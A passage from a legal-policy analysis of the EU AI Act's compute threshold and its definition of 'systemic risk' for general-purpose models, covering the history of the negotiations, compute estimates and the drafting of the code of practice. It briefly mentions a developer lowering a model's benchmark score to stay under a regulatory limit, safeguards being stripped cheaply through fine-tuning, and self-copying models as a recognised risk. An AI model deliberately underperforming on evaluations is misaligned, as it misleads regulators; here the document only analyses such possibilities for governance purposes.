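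The Spanish presidency of the Council considered training compute as a criterion the same month. Its report for the trilogue of 24 October proposed three tiers, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). All foundation models would have had transparency duties. "Very capable foundation models", defined by training compute, would have had additional duties. The third tier covered widely used general-purpose systems, defined by their number of business or retail users.

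*Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that the Council wanted the Commission to define the most powerful models within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament thought the definition important enough to include in the Act itself. On 9 November the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Ten days later the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers and would initially measure systemic risk by computing power. The final Act sets a numerical threshold, as Parliament wanted, and lets the Commission change it, which is close to what the Council wanted.

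*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a 2023 memo from the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, reported that the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, but did not say who favoured which. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the same range but cites the memo for it, so it is not independent confirmation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The EU negotiators settled on 10^25 that December.

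The public record does not show who proposed 10^25, but The Future Society's count of models suggests why it was attractive. No model exceeded 10^26 at the time, so a threshold at that level would have applied to no one. Ten models from six companies exceeded 10^24. Only two exceeded 10^25, OpenAI's GPT-4 and a model from the American company Inflection, and the second was unconfirmed. The AI safety field's work probably helped make compute the measure. There is much less reason to credit the field with the choice of 10^25, since GovAI's example was ten times higher and the organisations that lobbied in Brussels wanted a threshold ten times lower.

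### Calculating a model's compute

The rule of thumb already applied to ESM3 is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

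A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens uses about 3.8 × 10^25. These token counts are realistic, since leading models used around 15 trillion tokens by early 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025).

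| Threshold (FLOP) | Who put it forward | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^21 | Lowest figure that The Future Society reported | Above | Above |
| 10^24 | Bas; The Future Society | Above | Above |
| 10^25 | Article 51 of the Act | Below | Above |
| 10^26 | Anderljung and colleagues; US executive order | Below | Below |

A threshold of 10^24 would put both models in the stricter tier, 10^25 would include only the larger one, and 10^26 would include neither. Under the lowest figure, 10^21, the stricter tier would have included models that the Commission now considers too small to be general-purpose. The smaller model could also cross the final threshold of 10^25 with the same number of parameters if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

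Some participants in the debate misunderstood the unit. The Act uses FLOP to mean a number of operations, while FLOPS or FLOP/s means the number of operations a machine performs per second. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* and the European AI Forum both define the threshold's unit as a processing speed. The Forum adds that the measure generally relates to ordinary processors (CPUs) and not to GPUs, although companies train these models on GPUs. Heim and Koessler show how the two quantities relate using an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, about a thousand chips would need a year to reach 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

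### What the lawyers added

In the July 2023 paper's example, exceeding the compute threshold only marks a model as potentially dangerous. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model falls into the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, which can be challenged. A model below that figure can therefore still be in the tier, and a model above it can be removed.

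A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, since they already have to reserve the computers in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they must notify the Commission before the model exists.

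Under Article 52, a provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, which lets a company dispute its status as a "gatekeeper". The wording supports the comparison, because the Digital Markets Act uses the same phrase for the arguments a company must present to show that it is an exception despite meeting the thresholds. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has no such procedure, so a platform that objects to its designation has to go to court.

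The guidelines interpret this right narrowly. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, to show that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. It cannot avoid the stricter tier by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of fulfilling that tier's duties.

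The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider. The recital on designation, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, mentions the quality and size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Under the version negotiators had in December 2023, the Commission was to presume high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. The number of users had defined a separate tier in the Spanish proposal but became one criterion among several. A provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation, and must give new reasons.

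The Commission can change the training-compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

### The objections of 2023

Google objected to the whole approach in October 2023, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same, and developers kept changing all three. Small models such as Mistral 7B already performed surprisingly well. Google also argued that two models trained with equal compute would differ greatly in safety if only one had carefully checked data and continuous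 safety testing. It preferred performance benchmarks, which it compared to crash tests for cars, though it admitted that such benchmarks were not yet established.

The example of the two models is correct, but it is an argument against using compute to decide how safe a model is. Heim and Koessler use compute to decide which models to examine, and both models in Google's example might need examining before anyone could tell them apart. Benchmarks are less practical for this first step because nobody can run them on a model before it is trained. A developer might also lower a model's score on a particular benchmark to stay below a limit, whereas using less compute generally makes the model worse. Google's point about algorithms is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler concede that a fixed threshold will gradually correspond to more capable models, but they expect the change to be slow enough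 for regulators to update the threshold.

Google's position also shows that a company and its researchers can disagree. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which said that authorship did not imply endorsement by any author's employer.

The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, and three start-ups, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, wrote in their joint statement that compute had no correlation with capabilities beyond showing that a model was large. This goes too far, since even Google acknowledged an association. Their complaint that a fixed number would need constant updating was better founded. They proposed a tier based on openness instead. Providers that published their models, along with documentation of the risks and a guide to responsible use, would have had no further duties, while closed models would have faced outside testing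 and audits. That would have suited smaller open developers, but publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous, and the provider can't withdraw it afterward.

The start-ups also worried about cost. The Future Society replied that complying with Parliament's version of the rules, the strictest under consideration, would cost only an estimated 0.42% of the investment in a model at 10^25 FLOP. But it put that investment at €234 million by charging the purchase of all the hardware to a single model, which is questionable. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting enough chips for the final training run would cost about $7 million. Compliance, at just under €1 million, would be roughly 15% of that. The rental estimate is optimistic and leaves out staff, so the true share is probably between the two percentages, but for a small company that rents its computers it would be far more than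 0.42%.

In December 2023, Stanford CRFM, the research centre associated with the term "foundation model", proposed another alternative. It suggested two tiers, with stricter duties for models that had demonstrated a significant impact on society. Possible measures of impact included the number of paying customers, the number of applications built on the model, and how many of those were high-risk. The AI Office would have chosen the threshold. The centre offered this as a compromise between the negotiators' positions, not as its ideal law, and accepted that other measures might be needed if nobody could measure impact in time.

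Whether impact is a better measure than compute depends on what the tier is for. Counting the products that use a model makes sense if the worry is that its bias or errors will spread through thousands of them. If the worry is that a model could help somebody build a weapon, the regulator needs to know about it before release, when it has no users. Google similarly argued that a model with few users can do great harm if they work in critical sectors. The Act uses compute for the automatic presumption and leaves the number of users to the Commission's discretion, so in practice it gives priority to the worry about weapons.

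### Reinforcement learning and compute spent at use

When the negotiators chose 10^25, most of the compute for a leading language model went into pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

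Heim and Koessler disagreed with this recital in 2024 and recommended counting pre-training alone. They argued that the scaling laws described pre-training and that later phases typically used about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. Their recommendation was sensible at the time but is much less so now. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model spent 60% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the total would pass 10^25. The developer would then have to notify the Commission under the recital, but not under Heim and Koessler's rule. The formula 6ND doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because much of the compute is used to generate attempts. For such cases the guidelines' annex also has a hardware-based method, which starts from the chips used and how long they ran.

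Compute spent when a model is used is a bigger problem for the threshold. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often do better when given more time. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can in this way match one trained with more, and none of the extra computation counts towards the total. Caputo writes that the threshold may miss the real source of such a model's capabilities unless lawyers stretch the phrase "used for its training" quite far. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, but the argument holds whether or not pre-training had stalled, because developers have a second way to improve a model.

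Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold under Annex XIII, but it must find the model itself and justify its decision. Caputo expects this to become difficult if many more companies can build leading models.

### Falling costs, and how many models are above the line

Computing is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that a dollar buys twice as much machine-learning computation every 2.1 years. If that continues, the training run that cost $7 million in mid-2024 will cost less than $2 million by mid-2028. More companies, including smaller ones, will then cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But there is also a reason to lower it, because better algorithms will let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute. In October 2023, Bas had already called for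 periodic updates that would lower the threshold as algorithms improved and raise it as people got better at understanding and managing existing models.

The Act's definition supports raising the threshold. High-impact capabilities are those of "the most advanced" models, which the guidelines say is not a fixed level. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with training compute growing about fourfold a year. At that pace the frontier would have risen more than thirtyfold by the end of 2026, leaving a model just above 10^25 far below it. The model's provider would have a strong case for rebutting the presumption. Relying on rebuttals may be tolerable for a few models, but it is a slow way to correct an outdated threshold for dozens of them.

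There is no reliable count of models above the threshold in 2026. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market that had officially crossed it, three more that had crossed it by outside estimates, and perhaps a handful of others. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. Interpolating between these figures, assuming steady growth, would put the 2026 number in the dozens. The legal count may also be lower than a researcher's count, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model.

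The threshold is still 10^25 in the text of Article 51 on the Commission's website, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The amending law of that summer did not change the article. A consolidated text includes only changes that have already become law, so it doesn't show whether the Commission is preparing a delegated act.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Many companies adapt models trained by others. If every such company became a provider under the Act, thousands of them would have to document or even evaluate their modified models. The guidelines therefore say that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that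 only exceptional modifications will meet.

The one-third threshold is very high for large models. A third of the 405-billion-parameter model's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute to modify that model than the Act's threshold for a new one and still not become a provider. To become one, it would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion additional tokens, according to the formula. The Commission makes the test proportional because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute, and it wants to treat companies equally whatever size of model they modify. It acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify.

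The threshold is lower if a company modifying a model with systemic risk can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute. In that case, the threshold is a third of 10^25. For the 405-billion-parameter model, this is about a quarter of the figure that would apply if the developer had published its total compute. A company that meets either version of the test takes on the duties of the stricter tier for the modified model.

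Small modifications can add up, too. Suppose one company adds 30% to the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model, and another company adds the same amount again. The total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to just over 10^25, yet neither company becomes a provider under the one-third test. Removing a model's safeguards may take much less compute than either modification. The Commission could still rely on its broader test of a significant change in systemic risk, but it would have to examine what the modified model can do, which the compute test was supposed to make unnecessary.

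## What "systemic risk" means in the Act

The compute threshold mostly determines which models go into the stricter tier, but it doesn't define the dangers their providers must look for. The Act requires these providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". EU law had used that term, with different meanings, for financial crises and very large online platforms before the negotiators applied it to AI models.

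### Banks and platforms

In the 1930s, failures of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. Economists call the danger of such a breakdown systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), by the legal scholars Hacker and Edwards and the philosopher of AI Kasirzadeh, traces how the term spread through financial economics in the 1980s and 1990s. It quotes a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott, under which a risk is systemic if the whole system could break down, not just parts of it.

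After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU wrote the term into law in *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the financial system as a whole and issue warnings. The regulation originally defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. A 2019 amendment changed the wording slightly but kept the idea. Under the current definition, every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be "systemically important to some degree", so even a small lender can matter if enough other institutions depend on it.

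The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 uses the term "systemic risk" without defining it. Its rules on such risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 lists what these companies must assess: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health and minors.

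Whether a risk is systemic under the DSA depends mostly on how far and how fast harm spreads, and nothing has to collapse. The law places special emphasis on the algorithms that recommend content. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes a study, published by the Commission in 2023, that tried to measure systemic risk for disinformation and the war in Ukraine. The study combined the danger of the content with the size of its audience, so the more dangerous the content was, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to reach a systemic level.

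Legal scholars have criticised the DSA for lacking a core definition of systemic risk, which leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms. But the list of risks in Article 34 does settle some questions. It mentions the Charter right to non-discrimination, so a platform can't easily argue that large-scale discrimination falls outside it.

### How the term came to AI models

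The stricter tier seems to have been part of the negotiations before it got its final name. The Spanish presidency referred to "very capable foundation models", and the Commission's compromise of November 2023 called them models with "systemic risk".

They also had a precedent for the structure in the DSA. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that the DSA has basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the largest, and that the AI Act does the same with models. The article suggests that three things probably shaped the result: the shortage of time, that year's public argument about existential risk, and the similarity between moderating a platform's content and putting safeguards on a model.

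But the negotiators changed what makes a risk systemic. A platform enters the DSA's stricter regime because of its audience size, while systemic risks under Recital 111 of the AI Act "result from particularly high capabilities". Neither the financial regulation nor the DSA has an equivalent. The idea is close to the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation*, though no public record shows that the drafters took it from there.

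The examples of systemic risks in Recital 110 draw on all these traditions. The spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" could come from the DSA. Weapons development, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves are concerns of AI safety researchers. The last example, an event that sets off "a chain reaction" affecting a whole city, field of activity or community, is the closest to a banking crisis.

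| | Financial regulation | DSA | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | A definition | A list of risks | A definition, with examples in a recital |
| Source of the risk | Disruption in the financial system | Design, functioning and use of very large services | High-impact capabilities of GPAI models |
| What it harms | The internal market and the real economy | Rights, elections, public health and other public interests | The Union market, through reach or through harm to people or society |
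| How it spreads | Between institutions and markets | Among users | From a model to the products built on it |

### Articles 3(64) and 3(65), phrase by phrase

The text that the Council of the EU approved in May 2024 defines "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64) and uses that term to define "systemic risk" in Article 3(65).

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Because matching is enough, several providers can qualify at once, and "recorded" suggests that someone must have measured the capabilities. The article doesn't name any particular ability, such as writing malicious code or designing a virus, or specify how far behind the leader a model can be and still count. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal analysis from Stockholm University, calls the definition recursive because it measures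 advanced models against advanced models.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) begins with "a risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so risks under the Act differ in size as well as in kind.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This phrase causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the definition, because the Act doesn't explain what "specific" means.

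The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". Article 3 defines neither "significant impact" nor "Union market". The impact can result from "their reach", where the plural must refer to the models or their capabilities, or from harm that has happened or that a provider could reasonably foresee. The harm can be to fundamental rights, to health, safety or security, or to society in general. The Act's wording here is very close to the DSA's. Because foreseeable effects are enough, a provider can't wait for harm to occur before acting.

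A small change of wording made this condition easier to meet. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives a version of the December 2023 deal in which the risk needed a significant market impact due to its reach "and" negative effects on health, rights or society. The final text uses "or", so reach alone can meet the market condition.

Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's developer to the companies that build on it and then to their customers. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread, in contrast to the DSA's concern with horizontal spread among users.

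It is less clear how this definition fits with Article 51, which sorts models into the tier. Read literally, Article 51 puts a model in the tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues think the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, the tier would include an advanced model that could do no systemic harm because its guardrails were nearly perfect. Recital 112 supports their reading, since it allows a provider to show that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". Recital 111 supports the literal reading, because under it a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks".

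The Commission's guidelines reject the guardrails argument, and the stricter reading also fits poorly with Article 51. That article also lets the Commission designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. If every systemic risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities, the Commission could almost never use this power. The definition may therefore have little effect on which models are in the tier, but it has much more effect on what their providers must assess.

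### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

On the category reading, the kind of risk must be one that only the most advanced models pose, so very few risks would qualify. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a document listing about a dozen risks, including false statements, disinformation, weapons and threats to privacy. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, smaller models had already shown most of them. The one newly observed risk was that GPT-4, by interacting with other systems, could find risky alternatives to things its own safeguards blocked.

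On the level reading, older models may pose the same kind of risk, but the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. The size of the risk depends on both its probability and its severity. A risk that is roughly equal in old and new models doesn't qualify, however large it is.

Under the broad reading, the risk only has to come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if many other models share it. Producing text or images would count as such a capability, so providers would have to consider false statements and discrimination as well as weapons.

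Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the level reading prevails. It fits the Act's general definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks "increase with model capabilities". Against the broad reading, they point out that the Code and the Commission's guidelines both treat high-impact capabilities as something beyond generating text. They add that Article 51 ties these capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted, because almost every general-purpose model would then have high-impact capabilities.

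The argument from Article 51 is the strongest of these because it relies on the binding text. The Code and the guidelines came later, and neither binds the Court of Justice, so they mainly show how the Commission is likely to apply the definition. Recital 110 also counts against the category reading, for a reason that Hacker and colleagues don't mention. It lists harmful bias and disinformation as examples of systemic risk, and in 2024 these were not thought to come only from the newest models.

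### Biological weapons and hiring

Suppose someone with little training asks a model for help making a biological weapon. Older models can also give some help, so on the category reading this risk isn't systemic. That is hard to accept, because Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to developing such weapons. On the level reading, the risk is systemic if the most advanced models help an attacker significantly more than older ones do. On the broad reading, it is systemic regardless of how much older models help, because the model helps by writing text.

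Suppose many employers use a model to rank job applicants, and it marks down people from a particular ethnic group. The category reading excludes this risk because older models are also biased, while the broad reading includes it. On the level reading, the answer depends on how the most advanced models compare with the rest.

Suppose an older model raises the chance of a biological attack by 1 in 100,000 a year, a newer one raises it by 4 in 100,000, and an attack would kill 10,000 people. The older model then adds 0.1 expected deaths a year and the newer one adds 0.4, four times as many, so the risk is specific to the newer model. Suppose also that each model ranks a million applicants and wrongly rejects 3 in every 100 because of their origin. Each then causes 30,000 wrongful rejections. That is a lot of harm, but it is the same for both models, so it isn't systemic on the level reading.

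If employers use the newer model to rank five million people, it causes 150,000 wrongful rejections. Whether the risk is systemic depends on whether wider use counts toward its level.

Hacker and colleagues think it does, and conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act. The research they cite on bias is mixed. Training with feedback from people or other models has reduced some explicit bias in larger models. Implicit bias, meaning unstated associations between groups and traits, seems to have grown with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. A comparison across several models found that larger models were not always fairer. Hacker and colleagues therefore base their conclusion largely on the argument that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more.

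This argument is plausible, but a court could reasonably reject it. The definition mentions reach as a cause of market impact, separately from the requirement that the risk be specific to capabilities. A company with 50,000 CVs to rank may also choose a small, cheap model over the most advanced one. In the argument's favour, Recital 110 links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and mentions discrimination.

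| Reading of "specific" | Help with biological weapons | Discrimination in hiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category: only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | Excluded | Excluded |
| Level: the risk is significantly greater in the most advanced models | Included if they help attackers significantly more | Disputed |
| Broad: the risk comes from a capability these models have | Included | Included |

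The phrase about the value chain, by contrast, suits the rights lawyers' standard example better than the AI safety researchers'. Hiring discrimination fits it very well, because one biased model can sit inside the recruitment software of hundreds of companies. An attacker seeking dangerous knowledge may use the developer's own chatbot, so the harm never passes through another company's product. That risk can still count, since the same knowledge is available through every product built on the model unless somebody blocks it.

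The uncertainty about hiring matters more because the Act's requirements for recruitment software, which it classes as high-risk, don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, if discrimination isn't a systemic risk, neither the model's developer nor the seller of the recruitment software has to assess it under the Act's risk-management rules, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

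### Objections to the two conditions

Hacker and colleagues call it a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. They argue that less advanced models can also do widespread harm, as when people use image models far from the frontier to make fake nude pictures. An older model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even though its use and risks have not changed. If progress slows and many models perform about equally, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

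False statements, or "hallucinations", are a hard case for the definition because newer models tend to make fewer of them. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. On the level reading, a risk that shrinks as models improve is not specific to the best ones, even if it remains serious. The only way around this is to argue that advanced models make more convincing errors, which people act on more often. Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow argument.

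They compare the Act unfavourably with financial regulation, which deals with how the parts of a system interact. Several banks using different models trained on similar data might all sell the same assets at once, which could cause a crash even if no single model were especially capable. The Act's definition starts from the capabilities of models and does not obviously cover failures that arise from interactions between them.

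Their second objection is to the Union market condition. If it refers only to economic effects, it fits badly with damage to dignity or democracy, which may be grave but hard to express as a market impact. They suggest the condition may come from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the internal market. But the DSA has the same legal basis and no such condition, so the drafters weren't obliged to include it. The phrase may have come from the financial regulation's definition, which also refers to the internal market, though similar wording is weak evidence of borrowing.

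For now, Hacker and colleagues recommend a wider interpretation. They argue that law creates and limits the Union market and that fundamental rights are part of that law, so a serious effect on rights is an effect on the market. This is ingenious, but it makes the condition nearly redundant. In the long run, they would delete the condition. The dispute may not matter in the hiring example, since discrimination also has an economic cost when it keeps suitable people out of jobs.

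### Models inside platforms

The DSA and the AI Act can apply to the same product. X, for example, is a very large platform with a chatbot, Grok. Grok's model produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent, and the platform spread them.

Recital 118 of the AI Act covers models built into very large platforms and search engines. It presumes that a company that manages its risks under the DSA has also fulfilled the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The recitals of the 2026 amending law likewise make the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" for AI systems, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

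This saves companies from doing the same work twice, but it works only if the DSA assessment covers the model. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the recital seems to be written for platforms that developed their own models, but a platform may have bought its model from another company. Hacker and colleagues want each assessment to take account of the other. The operator of a search engine that shows AI-written answers would have to consider how its audience magnifies the model's mistakes, and the model's developer would have to consider the effects of showing the model's answers to millions of search users.

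### Carey's argument about uncertainty

Hacker and colleagues want a better definition of systemic risk, but Carey doubts that the concept can work at all. Although Carey accepts that the EU had to regulate general-purpose models, he or she argues that lawmakers used "systemic risk" to stand for everything they didn't know about these models, and that the Act then made that ignorance a permanent part of the law.

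Carey takes an example from EU fisheries law. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned the practice, since catching the largest fish removes those most likely to breed large offspring, but by then the law required it. Carey thinks the problem is worse for AI, because there is not yet a settled scientific belief to write into law.

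To deal with this, the Act lets the Commission update the threshold and the criteria. Carey argues that this only postpones the decision. The threshold and the comparison with "the most advanced" models are both based on models that already exist, and neither specifies which harms the law is meant to prevent. Carey borrows a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to describe such rules as formulas that give the impression "that something is happening".

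According to Carey, the Act largely leaves the choice of which risks count to the Code and to the providers, who helped draft the Code and have most of the technical knowledge. Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure, at the expense of fundamental rights. The Act also leaves a gap between its rules for models and its rules for systems. People encounter a model's risks through products built on it, but a company that builds a companion chatbot on a model with systemic risk may have only transparency duties, because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

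The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so Carey goes too far in writing that the threshold assumes smaller models pose no systemic risk. The threshold also gives more certainty than Carey allows. A company that plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows in advance that the Act will presume the model belongs in the stricter tier. But Carey is right that the company can't learn from the Act which risks it will have to assess there. The hiring example shows that specialists can read the same sentence carefully and still be unsure what it means.

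Carey doesn't propose a solution, and acknowledges that the alternatives have drawbacks. Detailed rules would quickly become outdated. Stricter duties for the companies that build on models would burden small firms and divide responsibility among many of them.

### The case for a narrow tier

The best defence of the Act's definition is practical. If every model that could do widespread harm counted as having systemic risk, the tier might include hundreds of models, many from small companies that could not afford the evaluations. The AI Office would have to spread its staff across all of them. A tier limited to the most advanced models mostly covers large companies, and it focuses supervision on the models whose abilities people understand least. Dangerous new abilities will usually appear in these models before they appear in cheaper ones, which also gives regulators some time to respond.

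A narrow tier is easier to accept if other rules deal with harms from ordinary models. In 2026 the legislators responded to fake nude images by banning AI systems made to produce them without consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies however advanced the underlying model is, and the legislators left the definition of systemic risk unchanged. But other rules may arrive late, as the postponement of those for recruitment software shows.

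Hacker and colleagues accept most of the practical case, agreeing that a legislator may want to spare small firms, draw a clear line and concentrate enforcement. But they object that the Act hides the choice of which models to regulate inside a definition of risk. They would define systemic risk broadly and then state separately which models the duties cover, using compute, benchmark results, release date or company size.

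This would be clearer. The tier could still cover the same few providers, but they would have to assess every serious risk of their models, including discrimination that is no worse than in older ones. Small firms would remain outside the tier, so the wish to spare them is no argument against the change. The AI Office would have more to check for each model, so the objection that supervision is scarce still has some force. On balance, their proposal is better than the present text, as long as the limit on covered models stays.

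### Mistranslated or redefined

If the drafters were trying to carry over the meaning from finance, they did it badly. The Act doesn't require that any system be in danger of breaking down, and it attributes the risk to the capabilities of models, whereas financial regulators would look at the links between institutions.

The negotiators more likely gave the term a new meaning on purpose. They had a recent example in the DSA, where the EU had already moved away from the financial meaning and used "systemic" to mean little more than harmful to society on a large scale. They also needed a legal name for the tier of very capable models. Legislators usually give a familiar term a special meaning by defining it, as Article 3 does here, and two recitals repeat the definition's link to capabilities.

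The drafters worked quickly, though, and the text has flaws as a result. Recital 111 attributes systemic risks to high capabilities, then lets a model qualify through its reach alone. The reference to the Union market has no clear purpose. The list of protected interests follows the DSA so closely that a rights lawyer would expect the same coverage, but the word "specific" narrows it. An AI safety researcher would find that word unremarkable, because the field had been discussing dangers peculiar to frontier models all year.

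The amending law the EU adopted in July 2026 changed other definitions in Article 3 but not those of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. This is only modest evidence that legislators were content with them, because the law was meant to simplify compliance for companies, and reopening the definition of systemic risk would have restarted the argument over which risks it should cover.

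## Who drafted the code of practice

The argument over which risks providers must assess moved to the Code, which thirteen independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Most of them worked outside the EU institutions and even outside the EU. One of them, Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt who co-chaired the work on copyright, later published a detailed account of the process. He was judging his own work, though, and a confidentiality duty limited what he could report.

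### An idea from three governments

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models in a "non-paper", an informal document that EU governments use to float a position. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). In passages quoted by TechInformed, the three governments opposed "un-tested norms", argued that the risks lie in how AI systems are used and not in the technology, and called for developers to write model cards, which give basic information about a model. Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would initially carry no penalties.

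Neither the Council nor Parliament had asked for such codes. Parliament had proposed only a regular dialogue between the AI Office and providers about compliance and good practice. Codes entered the Act during the trilogues, and Peukert concludes that they "apparently" came from the non-paper. He is right to be cautious, because the EU already had several codes to copy. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, list a 2016 code on hate speech, a 2018 code on disinformation, and the codes of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which they consider the closest precedent. But the timing supports Peukert's conclusion, because the non-paper became public about three weeks before the political deal, when the negotiators needed something to offer the three largest member states.

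In the non-paper, codes would have replaced legal duties. The negotiators instead wrote the duties into the Act, with fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, and a code only helps a provider show that it has met them.

In EU product law, harmonised standards normally set out in detail how to comply. In CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a commentary on the first draft, Laura Caroli explains that the legislators could not wait for a standard because the duties would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force, standards take much longer to develop, and few companies had settled practices for managing the risks of general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the GPAI rules, which were introduced late, were still rather vague, so somebody had to fill in the details quickly.

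### What a signature is worth

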